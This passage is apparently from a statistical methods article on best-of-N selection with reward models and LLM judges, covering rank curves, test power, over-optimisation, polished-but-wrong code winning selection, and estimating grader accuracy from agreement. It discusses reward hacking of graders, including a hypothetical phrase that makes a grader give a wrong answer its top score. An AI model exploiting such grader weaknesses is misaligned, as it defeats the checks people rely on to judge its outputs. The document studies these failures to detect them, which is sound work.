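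The estimate in the last row, at N = K, uses only the top-scoring candidate from each prompt, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest N that matters.

*V-STaR* (2024) proposed this estimator to replace repeated random sampling, which it says takes a lot of compute and has high variance. Its formula assumes that no two scores are equal. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule-governed decisions, uses the same weights on pools of 16 responses and breaks ties by the order of the responses. Gui and colleagues average over ties, which seems better for detecting noise. If a data file lists the correct answers to each prompt first and the grader gives every answer the same score, choosing the earliest tied answer makes the grader look excellent, while averaging gives it a flat curve.

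#### An interval for the trend

The points on the curve come from overlapping subsets of one pool, so their errors are correlated. An ordinary regression would therefore give a confidence interval that is far too narrow. It is safer to reduce each prompt to one number and treat the prompts as the observations, as with the AUC.

One such number is V_N − V_1 for a value of N chosen in advance. Another is the slope of the prompt's V_N against m_N. This slope estimates ρσ under the normal model, and it averages zero for an uninformative grader. For the prompt with eight candidates, the slope over the four points in the table is 0.35. If 200 prompts had an average slope of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would be 0.021 and the 95% interval would run from 0.008 to 0.092. Because this interval excludes zero, the team could conclude that quality rises with N.

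Working by prompt also handles repeated answers, as in the earlier checksum example. When each prompt has one right and one wrong answer, equally common, the checksum grader's V_N rises to 1 or falls to 0 on each prompt as N grows. The average over prompts stays flat in expectation, but with 200 prompts its 95% margin at large N is about 7 points.

A team that examines several values of N needs wider intervals because it has more chances to find a gain by accident. Gui and colleagues bootstrap over prompts 2,000 times and build intervals that hold for all the comparisons at once. To apply this "max-t" method here, the team calculates how many standard errors each V_N moves from its original estimate in each resample, and records the largest move. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96. For six values of N, it would lie between 1.96 and 2.64, the value from the cruder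 Bonferroni correction.

This use of the curve seems to have no established name. The most similar published method is Gui and colleagues' own audit, which uses the same curve to find graders that make large N harmful rather than to find noise.

### Which N detects a weak signal

The gain grows with N, but whether a larger N makes a better test depends on which candidates the team labels.

#### Labelling only the kept candidate

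Suppose a person has to read every labelled output, and generating and scoring candidates is cheap. For each prompt the team labels the best-of-N pick and one freshly drawn candidate for comparison. Under the normal model the expected difference is ρ × m_N within-prompt standard deviations. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number of labels needed in each arm is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ρ × m_N)².

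With a correlation of 0.2, this requires about 1,230 labels per arm at N = 2 and about 71 at N = 64. The larger N requires fewer labels but more generation, since 71 pools of 64 contain over 4,500 candidates, while 1,230 pools of 2 contain fewer than 2,500.

These figures assume that both arms use the same prompts. If they used different prompts, differences in prompt difficulty would add noise. In Landesberg's main study, 81% of the variance in the labels was between prompts. With that much variance between prompts, the team would need about five times as many labels if the arms used different prompts.

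Comparing the top-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one instead of a random one doubles the expected difference. This cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, or about 18 per arm at N = 64. But the lowest-scoring of 64 answers may be blank or garbled, so a grader could pass just by recognising broken answers, even if it can't rank the rest.

#### Labelling the whole pool

If the team has labelled every candidate, as it can when a program checks the answers, small N is usually better instead. The gain is then a linear rank statistic, an average of the candidates' qualities with weights that depend only on rank. The weight at rank u is N u^(N−1) − 1.

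If scores are noise, the variance of this average is σ² divided by the number of candidates, times

∫₀¹ (N u^(N−1) − 1)² du = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

The expected gain is ρσm_N. With n candidates in all, the gain divided by its standard error is therefore

√n × ρ × m_N × √(2N − 1)/(N − 1).

The best possible test for a weak normal signal reaches √n × ρ. The efficiency of the best-of-N test is the square of the ratio of its value to this maximum. At 50% efficiency, it needs twice as much data as the best possible test.

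| N | Labels per arm, only kept and random picks labelled (ρ = 0.2) | Efficiency, whole pool labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,230 | 95% |
| 4 | 370 | 82% |
| 8 | 194 | 62% |
| 16 | 126 | 43% |
| 32 | 92 | 28% |
| 64 | 71 | 18% |

The efficiency falls because, when N is large, the estimate depends on the few candidates near the top and most of the labels go unused. Going from N = 2 to N = 64 makes the expected gain about four times larger but the standard error almost ten times larger. The figures in the last column apply to pools much larger than N. With pools of exactly 64 candidates, the efficiency at N = 64 is only about 9%.

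The opening example had 500 prompts with 64 candidates each, and 30% of the candidates were correct. Suppose the team labels every candidate, the candidates are independent, and the grader's scores have a correlation of only 0.05 with correctness.

| N | Expected gain | 95% margin of error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | ±0.3 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 points | ±1.5 | 5.4 |
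| 64 | 5.4 points | ±4.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest gain gives by far the strongest evidence. A team that measured only V_64, because it plans to use the grader that way, would miss this signal in about a quarter of such experiments. The team would still need V_64 to know how much selection improves its outputs.

Large N is again more efficient than small N when the signal is confined to the top ranks. Suppose a grader recognises outstanding answers and scores all the others at random, so that Q is higher in the top 5% of ranks and constant below. The same calculation gives efficiencies against this pattern of 14% for the best-of-2 test, 79% for best-of-32 and 56% for best-of-64.

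### Patterns that one value of N misses

A single value of N can miss a signal completely. Suppose quality is highest at both ends of the score range and lowest in the middle, with

Q(u) − μ = c × (6u² − 6u + 1).

The bracket is 1 at the lowest rank, −0.5 in the middle and 1 at the highest rank. A grader that rewards length could produce something like this if the best answers were either very short or very long. Best-of-2 gains c × (3 − 4 + 1) = 0, so the AUC is 0.5. Best-of-4 gains c × (4 − 4.8 + 1) = 0.2c. In general the gain is

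c × (N − 1)(N − 2) / ((N + 1)(N + 2)).

If 30% of answers are correct and c is 10 percentage points, the share of correct answers is 30% at N = 2, 32% at N = 4 and 39.1% at N = 64. The most efficient choice for detecting this pattern in a fully labelled pool is N = 10 or 11, where the share is about 35%.

The same approach also detects the problem with the earlier grader that gave middling scores to the best candidates, because best-of-4 selection with that grader lowers the share of correct answers from 30% to 25.6%.

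A sensible plan for a fully labelled pool is therefore to use N = 2 as the main test, since it is the most sensitive to an ordinary trend, and to add one moderate value such as 8 and the value the team will use in practice. The extra tests raise the chance of a false positive by less than independent tests would, because their errors are correlated. When scores are noise, the correlation between the errors in the gains is 0.92 for N = 2 and N = 4, and 0.94 for N = 32 and N = 64. It is only 0.30 for N = 2 and N = 64, so those two values provide largely separate evidence.

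#### A flat curve at every N means a flat Q

Could some pattern in Q escape every value of N? It could not. If V_N = μ for all N, then Q is constant.

Write E(u) = Q(u) − μ and assume that quality is bounded. If V_N = μ for every N, the identity gives

∫₀¹ E(u) u^(N−1) du = 0 for N = 1, 2, 3, …

A polynomial is a sum of multiples of these powers of u, so ∫ E × P = 0 for every polynomial P. Polynomials can also approximate any bounded function as closely as we like in mean square. Choose P so that ∫ (E − P)² is at most some small ε. Then

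∫ E² = ∫ E × (E − P) + ∫ E × P = ∫ E × (E − P).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by √(∫ E²) × √ε, so ∫ E² is at most ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, ∫ E² = 0. E is therefore zero at all ranks except possibly a set of total length zero, which selection never picks from.

The proof is even shorter for a finite pool. Let r_j be the average quality, over prompts, of the candidate with the j-th lowest score. V_K is r_K, so if V_K = μ, the top rank has average quality μ. V_(K−1) depends only on the top two ranks, so if it also equals μ, the second rank must have average quality μ too. Repeating this step for the rest of the curve shows the same for every lower rank. The K values of the curve contain the same information as the K rank averages, so a team can plot whichever it finds easier to read.

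Reporting only N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as is usual, leaves a theoretical gap. By a classical theorem of Müntz, some curves Q that are not flat give the same V_N at every power of two. Gui and colleagues prove that V_N can't have more turns than Q, and their argument implies that such a Q would have to turn up and down infinitely often, which is unlikely for a real grader. Sampling error is a much bigger practical obstacle, because measured values of V_N are never exactly equal. Showing that a curve is nearly flat therefore requires an equivalence test, as it does for J.

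When answers are either right or wrong, the full curve can therefore in principle detect any dependence within a prompt. When quality is graded, the curve can miss dependence, because Q can be flat even when dependence exists, as in the earlier essay example.

### A curve for proof grading

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a curve with both baselines needed for this kind of test. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025. Human experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7, with two experts grading half of them.

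The graders were also based on o3. The main one, ProofGrader, uses a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem to score each proof from 0 to 7. It scores each proof five times and takes the median. A simpler grader only labels a proof correct or incorrect. The upper baseline, the human oracle, picks the proof with the highest human score among the n candidates. The lower baseline is the mean human score of those n proofs, which is the expected score of a random pick.

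ProofGrader's curve rises with n and stays close to the oracle's. At n = 16, the proofs it selects have a mean human score of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the oracle and 2.48 for the correct/incorrect grader. Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between the correct/incorrect grader and the oracle. Recovery is measured from a random pick instead, so ProofGrader's recovery is at least 78% if the correct/incorrect grader does at least as well as a random pick.

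The correct/incorrect grader's score of 2.48 also shows why the lower baseline matters. The score looks poor next to 4.62, but determining whether the grader is weak or pure noise requires comparing it with the mean baseline, not the oracle. Part of the grader's weakness comes from ties, since it can't separate a proof worth 5 from one worth 7 if it calls both correct.

The estimates are rough because they come from only 29 problems. If the difference between two graders' picks had a standard deviation of 2 marks across problems, the 95% margin of error for the average difference would be about 0.7 marks. ProofGrader's lead of 1.66 marks over the simpler grader is well outside that margin, but its gap of 0.48 marks from the oracle is within it. At n = 16 each problem has only one subset, so the right-hand end of each curve depends on one pick per problem.

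Ma and colleagues estimated the curves from random subsets because they considered that going through every subset would take too much computation. For graders that score each proof separately, they could have used the weights from the sorted pool to get the exact average with almost no computation. Random subsets are more useful for the tournaments they also tested, in which the model compares proofs in pairs, because the winner can depend on which other proofs are present. These tournaments also clearly beat the mean baseline, but did less well than ProofGrader.

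The curve's main strength is its human labels, but they are not fully independent of the grader. The experts used a marking scheme that a language model had generated for each problem, and ProofGrader used the same kind of scheme. On a separate set of 435 proofs, the o3 grader agreed less well with the experts when Ma and colleagues gave it a newly generated scheme instead of the one the experts had used. Some of ProofGrader's success may therefore come from sharing the experts' criteria, including any mistakes in them.

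## What a rising, flat or falling best-of-N curve shows

If a grader's scores are pure noise, its best-of-N curve is flat, so a fall too large to be explained by sampling error is as much evidence against noise as a rise. A flat stretch is harder to interpret because an informative grader's curve can also flatten or even fall.

### Why a pass/fail grader levels off

The earlier grader passes 60% of correct candidates and 50% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.1. When 40% of candidates are correct, its overall pass rate is 54%, and the pass/fail formula gives the following curve.

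| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept candidates that are correct | 40.0% | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

The ceiling of 44.4% is the share of correct candidates among those that pass. With four candidates, there is already a 96% chance that at least one passes. After that, more candidates only add ties, which the grader can't break.

Selecting with the grader gains 4.4 percentage points over a random pick (N = 1). A team that compared only best-of-8 with best-of-64 would find a difference of 0.02 points and might wrongly conclude that the grader is useless. A language-model judge that gives its top mark to most plausible answers will also plateau early.

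### Why the curve has no more turns than Q

An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current leader. It moves the winner from below rank u to above it if all N earlier candidates rank below u and the new one ranks above, which has probability u^N × (1 − u). Gui and colleagues use this to write the gain from one more candidate as

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in mean quality at rank u. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is rank 0.8 for N = 4 and rank 0.99 for N = 99. Whether the curve rises or falls at a given N therefore depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls around the top 1/N of ranks.

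As N grows, the weight shifts steadily toward higher ranks. Averaging Q's changes with these weights can smooth out a turn but can't add one, so the curve has no more turns than Q. If Q rises throughout, the curve never falls. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the curve has at most one peak, so the team can stop at the first N where adding another candidate no longer helps.

The rule also holds exactly for a curve estimated from a finite pool. If the estimated curve turns, the measured quality by rank also turns, though sampling error can produce both turns. Averaging over prompts can also add turns, for example if Q peaks at a low rank on easy prompts and at a high rank on hard ones.

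### How the largest errors decide what happens at large N

To find out when Q starts to fall, Gui and colleagues study a grader whose score is quality plus an error, S = R + e. They assume that quality is bounded and that the error is independent of it. If answers are either right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0), a candidate with score s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. By Bayes' rule, a high score is good evidence that the candidate is right only if an error of s is much rarer than an error of s − 1.

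The table shows the share of correct candidates at each score when 30% of all candidates are correct. The last column drops the independence assumption and gives incorrect candidates errors with twice the spread.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Normal error, wider for incorrect candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% | 46% |
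| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% | under 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 39% | about 0% |
| 100 | about 100% | 54% | 31% | about 0% |

With normal (Gaussian) error, each additional point of error is rarer than the one before, by a factor that keeps growing. The highest scores therefore belong almost entirely to correct candidates, and the curve keeps rising towards the best possible quality. It rises slowly because the largest of N normal errors grows slowly with N.

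The density of a Laplace distribution falls by the same factor, here about 2.7, for every extra point of error. All scores above 1 are therefore equally good evidence of correctness, so the curve levels off at 54%. Extra candidates eventually stop helping, even though the grader is informative.

Under a heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of correctness. At large N, the candidates with the largest errors get the highest scores, and the share of correct ones among those selected returns to 30%. Selection does help at moderate N, so the curve must have a peak. For this error distribution with half the candidates correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11. With 5 degrees of freedom, which makes extreme errors rarer, the best N is 22 to 24.

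In the last column, nearly all the very high scores belong to incorrect candidates because their scores vary more. A grader might behave like this if correct answers resemble one another while wrong ones range from gibberish to highly polished. The AUC in this column is 0.67, so best-of-2 raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 37%, but best-of-64 lowers it to about 6%. More generally, if errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of quality, selection tends towards that level as N grows, even if it is the worst one.

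*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the upper ends of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. It too finds that normally distributed scores can produce a falling curve if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough.

Gui and colleagues also find that, for independent errors, no distribution of quality can make the curve fall if and only if the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. Normal and Laplace densities are log-concave, but heavy-tailed ones are not. Squeezing heavy-tailed scores into a range such as 0 to 100 does not remove the risk of a fall, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

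### Simulations and real reward models

Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of quality distribution, error type and correlation between score and quality, with 20,000 pools of 512 candidates for each. In the main set, where quality was uniformly distributed, the curve rose and then fell in all 24 combinations with the heaviest-tailed errors. No combination with normal or Laplace errors had a statistically supported fall. The main simulations satisfy the assumptions of the mathematics, so these results mostly confirm it, but they also show how large N has to be before the curve falls. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the level of random choice.

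A higher correlation delayed the fall but did not prevent it. For the heaviest-tailed error, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the drop after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

In six further simulations, the grader's errors were normally distributed but spread most widely for poor candidates. Four of these curves fell, one to below the quality of a random choice. In another of the simulations, the grader ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet quality dropped by 0.60 standard deviations after N = 32.

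#### Mathematics answers

In a test with real reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K, an easier set of school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers both with and without the question, which gave 16 curves. Only one curve had a statistically supported fall. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 5.97 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

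The top 1% of ranks had also changed. Answers there were correct 5.4 points more often than average with the question, and 3.1 points less often without it.

The failure may have come from the template rather than the missing question, because the answer-only format also presented the answer as if the user had written it. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the drop was 0.8 points and not significant.

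#### Code

The other real data came from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four 2024 models on five tasks. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each task, for 65 combinations in total. In six of these, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Eurus-RM-7B did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other graders made results worse at every N above 1. At N = 32, Starling-7B lost 16.5 points, InternLM2-7B lost 17.1 and Nemotron-340B lost 7.6. These three ranked fewer than half of pairs correctly, so even a best-of-2 test could have revealed the problem. Eurus ranked 53.7% of pairs correctly, so its fault appeared only at larger N.

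The high-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. The effect of selection also depended on the generator. The top responses Eurus chose were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written the programs, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. An N that is safe for one generator may therefore be harmful for another.

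### Auditing the top ranks

A team with labelled pools can check for this problem before choosing N. For each reward model and task, Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half and proceed as follows.

1. On one half, calculate the tail excess, which is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32.
2. If the tail excess is negative, find the N that gives the highest accuracy on that half and make it the cap. Otherwise keep N = 32.
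3. Measure what the cap gains on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Using separate halves matters because the N that looks best on a sample owes part of its advantage to chance.

In nine of the 130 half-by-half tests, eight of them on MBPP+, the cap selected on one half would have given a clear gain on the other. Tail excess identified those nine with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for rank accuracy, the share of pairs the grader orders correctly. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042. On this evidence, the audit is no better than rank accuracy at finding the graders at risk. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of only 0.355.

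Rank accuracy did well here because the reward models with bad top ranks also ranked pairs poorly overall. A grader can have bad top ranks and still rank most pairs correctly, as the simulated grader with 82.8% rank accuracy shows. The audit's other advantage is that it suggests which N to use.

In the six cases with negative tail excess, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Averaged over all 65 combinations, the gain was less than 1 point. Soft selection, which picks candidates at random but favours those with higher scores, improved accuracy by almost exactly as much in the same six cases. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection on robot-control models and found only a modest benefit, and no single degree of softness worked best for every kind of error.

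### The ROC curve of an imperfect verifier

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour using the ROC curve, a standard tool for classifiers. For every score threshold, the curve plots the share T of correct candidates that score above it against the share F of incorrect candidates that do. The AUC is the area under this curve.

To derive accuracy from it, consider one incorrect candidate that a share F of incorrect candidates outscores. It wins if each of the other N − 1 candidates scores lower. Any one of them does so with probability (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T), where p is the share of correct candidates. F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and any of the N candidates could be the incorrect winner, so

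V_N = 1 − (1 − p) × N ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF.

The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold is the density of correct candidates at that score divided by the density of incorrect ones. If the slope never increases as the threshold falls, the ROC curve is concave, Q never falls, and neither does the best-of-N curve. This is the same condition that follows from the quality-by-rank curve. As N grows, accuracy approaches

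p × m / (p × m + 1 − p),

where m is the slope at the strictest threshold. The pass/fail grader's ROC curve starts with a straight line from F = 0, T = 0 to F = 0.5, T = 0.6. Its slope is 1.2, which gives 0.48/1.08 = 0.444, the ceiling found earlier.

The ROC curve also helps compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time until one scores above a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, though both approach the same accuracy as that number grows. With the pass/fail grader, drawing until the first pass takes 1.85 candidates on average and gives 44.4% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for best-of-2.

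The ROC formula applies to right-or-wrong answers to a single prompt. The quality-by-rank curve also works for graded quality and for averages over prompts, so it suits most tests better. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on individual mathematics questions, the ROC formula predicted accuracy closely. However, they used the same 1,000 sampled answers per question to estimate the ROC curve and to measure accuracy, so the close match is weaker evidence than it would be with separate samples.

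### Why a curve can't be extended beyond the pool

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the grader give a wrong answer its highest score. With 64 candidates for each of 500 prompts, we would expect about three such outputs in total. They would affect the choice for 0.6% of prompts at N = 64, too few to notice. At N = 10,000, such outputs would decide the choice for 63% of prompts.

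If two quality-by-rank curves differ only in the top fraction d of ranks, their best-of-N curves differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N times the range of quality. This bound stays small until N is near 1/d. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool can rule out a later fall. For any pool size, some other grader would produce almost the same curve up to that size, after which its curve would fall back to the quality of a random choice.

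Dorner and colleagues prove a more extreme version of this result for right-or-wrong answers. If best-of-N accuracy with a grader would level off below 100%, other graders can match it as closely as we like up to any chosen N, yet end at 0% or 100%. If we know that the ROC curve is concave, we can rule out a fall, but we still can't tell how high accuracy will go. In their test on all of GSM8K, selection with a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge was equally accurate at small N, and accuracy differed only at larger N.

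A smooth rise up to N = 32 is therefore good evidence that the grader is informative, but not that N = 256 is safe.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this fall. Human labels were too expensive, so the experiment used labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. Smaller reward models trained on the gold model's labels then selected answers by best-of-N. As N grew, the gold model's score for the selected answers rose and then fell.

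Gao and colleagues described the gold score with the formula d × (α − βd), where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Here d is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. They also noted that independent normal errors alone could not produce a fall in the gold score, which agrees with the later theory.

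In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and tested N up to 8,192. The largest gain at any N tested grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain needs far more data. Both studies measure quality with another reward model, which may have its own faults.

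*From Curiosity to Caution* measured the fall by the share of answers that were correct. Selection with one reward model reached 79.3% accuracy on GSM8K but dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Lowering the scores of unusual answers made the drop on GSM8K smaller, with accuracy peaking at 82.6% and ending at 81.1%.

These falls seem to conflict with the experiments by Gui and colleagues, which showed no supported fall on GSM8K. Both studies tested the same small Skywork reward model, and its curve fell only in *From Curiosity to Caution*. That study used a different generator, Llama 3.2 3B, and went up to N = 512 instead of 256. Either difference could explain the result. Over-optimisation is therefore better treated as specific to a grader, generator and N than as a general law.

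Best-of-N can still be worth using when the curve falls at large N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the same model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure if the reward model orders most typical pairs correctly, although too large an N can do harm.

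### The same 1,920 programs under two instructions

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a nearly flat curve from a real judge. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then judged them without seeing the unit tests. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the share of selected programs that the judge accepted from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two shares grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points.

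This result does not show that the verdicts are noise. In a related check on programs for the same problems, the judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of incorrect ones, so its pooled J was 0.44. If each program had a 30% chance of being correct, whatever the problem, and the judge were equally good on all problems, best-of-16 would select a correct program about 46% of the time. The judge may instead have been recognising easy problems, or most problems may have had only correct or only incorrect candidates. An oracle curve would help distinguish these explanations.

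Zhou also had other judges grade the same 1,920 programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. The table shows the gap at N = 16 between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 points | +72.2 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 points | +15.5 points |
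| Gemma-3-12B | +52.2 points | +63.7 points |

The programs and their test results were the same throughout, so the large swings in the judge's acceptance rate come from the wording of the instruction. These swings show that a judge's acceptance rate can be a very poor estimate of correctness, but they don't show which instruction selects better programs.

In the related check, the Llama judge accepted 10% of correct programs and no incorrect ones under the strict instruction. Under the lenient instruction, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of incorrect ones. J was therefore weak in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.05. But for a problem with 30% correct candidates, the pass/fail formula predicts that best-of-16 picks a correct program 56% of the time under the strict instruction and 31% under the lenient one. The strict instruction is much more useful for selection because the few programs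 it passes are all correct, while most of those passed under the lenient one are wrong. These estimates are rough, because the acceptance rates come from small samples and real problems differ in difficulty.

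## Agreement between graders as evidence

A team without quality labels may run a second grader and take agreement between the two as a sign that both work. For candidates to the same prompt, the argument is:

1. The two graders agree more often than they would by chance.
2. Once we know a candidate's quality, one grader's error gives no information about the other's.
3. So the scores of both graders carry information about quality.

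The conclusion does follow. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(S₁, S₂) = Cov(E[S₁ | R], E[S₂ | R]) + E[Cov(S₁, S₂ | R)].

If errors are independent given quality, the last term is zero, so any covariance between the graders comes from how their average scores vary with quality. That covariance is zero if either grader has the same average score at every level of quality. For pass/fail graders it equals p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂, so a positive covariance shows that J₁ and J₂ have the same sign. Both could be negative, in which case the graders agree because both are misleading.

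Inferring accuracy from agreement depends almost entirely on the assumption that the graders' errors are independent. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and two graders with independent errors each pass 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of candidates, compared with 50% by chance. Now suppose half the candidates are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and each grader independently passes 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. They again agree on 68% of candidates, but each passes correct and incorrect candidates at the same rate, so J is zero for both. The two cases produce the same votes in the same proportions, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

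The team should also measure agreement within prompts, because two graders that only recognise easy prompts will agree strongly across a whole dataset.

### Three graders

With three graders, the same assumption yields an estimate of how informative each one is. Write each score as Sᵢ = aᵢR + eᵢ, where the errors are unrelated to quality and to one another. If quality has variance σ², the covariance between graders 1 and 2 is a₁a₂σ², and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Then

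cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = a₁²σ²,

which is the part of grader 1's variance that comes from quality. Dividing by the total variance of S₁ and taking the square root gives the size of grader 1's correlation with quality, √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃), where r stands for the correlation between two graders. If the true correlations with quality are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the graders correlate at 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 with one another, and the formula returns √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8 for grader 1.

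Three graders could instead ignore quality but each have a correlation of 0.6 with length, and be otherwise independent. Every pair would then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The formula measures whatever the graders have in common, which here is length, and it gives √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.6. The team would conclude that each grader has a correlation of 0.6 with quality when the true figure is zero.

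The formula can also rank graders in the wrong order when some of them share a bias. Suppose graders 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.3 with quality and 0.6 with length, while grader 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with quality and none with length. Graders 1 and 2 then correlate at 0.45 with each other and at 0.18 with grader 3. The formula gives 0.67 for graders 1 and 2 but only 0.27 for grader 3, the best of the three, because grader 3 doesn't share their length bias.

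Nutrition researchers use the same formula, which they call the "method of triads", to estimate how well a food questionnaire measures what people eat. The other two measurements are usually an interview about the past day's food and a marker in the blood. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that the method can mislead because errors in the questionnaire and the interview are often correlated. Estimates can also exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* (2020), the estimate for vitamin B12 was 1.10.

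Some of these researchers therefore treat the triads estimate as an upper limit and the questionnaire's correlation with the blood marker as a lower limit. For serum folate in the Dutch women, the limits were 0.86 and 0.24. The lower limit also applies to graders. If a judge's errors are independent of the errors in, say, a set of unit tests, the correlation between the judge's scores and the test results is the product of their correlations with quality, so it can't be larger than either of those correlations.

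### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the version for categories. They were studying errors in patient records, where nobody knows the true answer. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the model's key assumption is that annotators' responses are independent given the true label.

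For pass/fail graders, the unknowns are the share of correct candidates, p, and each grader's pass rates for correct and incorrect candidates. The fitting procedure starts with a guess for these values. It uses the current estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each candidate is to be correct, then re-estimates the values using those probabilities in place of labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

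Three graders can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, so there is generally no data left to check the independence assumption. Four graders give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which makes some violations detectable. But if the graders' votes are related only through response length, they are independent given length, and the model fits perfectly with long responses labeled as correct.

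The model also has a sign ambiguity. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct and each grader passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. The votes would look the same if 60% were correct and each grader passed 30% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones. J is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) find the same ambiguity in a three-grader formula for yes/no votes, which determines accuracies only "up to sign". They resolve it by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) instead starts the fitting procedure from the assumption that most annotators are consistent, which steers it towards the solution with positive J.

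That belief is often reasonable, but it is close to what the team wanted to test. A few labels would determine the sign. In this example, knowing that 40% of candidates are correct, rather than 60%, would be enough.

### Selecting with one grader and measuring with another

A team might try to avoid labels by selecting the best of N candidates with grader 1 and scoring the winner with grader 2. This fixes one problem. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a judge whose scores vary from call to call will favour candidates that scored high by chance, and that an independent evaluation does not reuse those lucky scores.

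Scoring grader 1's winner with a second grader does not remove a bias that the two share. Under the normal model, grader 2's average score for the winner rises r₁₂ times as much as grader 1's, measured in standard deviations, where r₁₂ is the within-prompt correlation between the graders. If their errors are independent given quality, r₁₂ is the product of their correlations with quality, so a rise in grader 2's score reflects a real gain. For two of the graders that favor length, r₁₂ is 0.36, so grader 2's score rises even though quality does not change.

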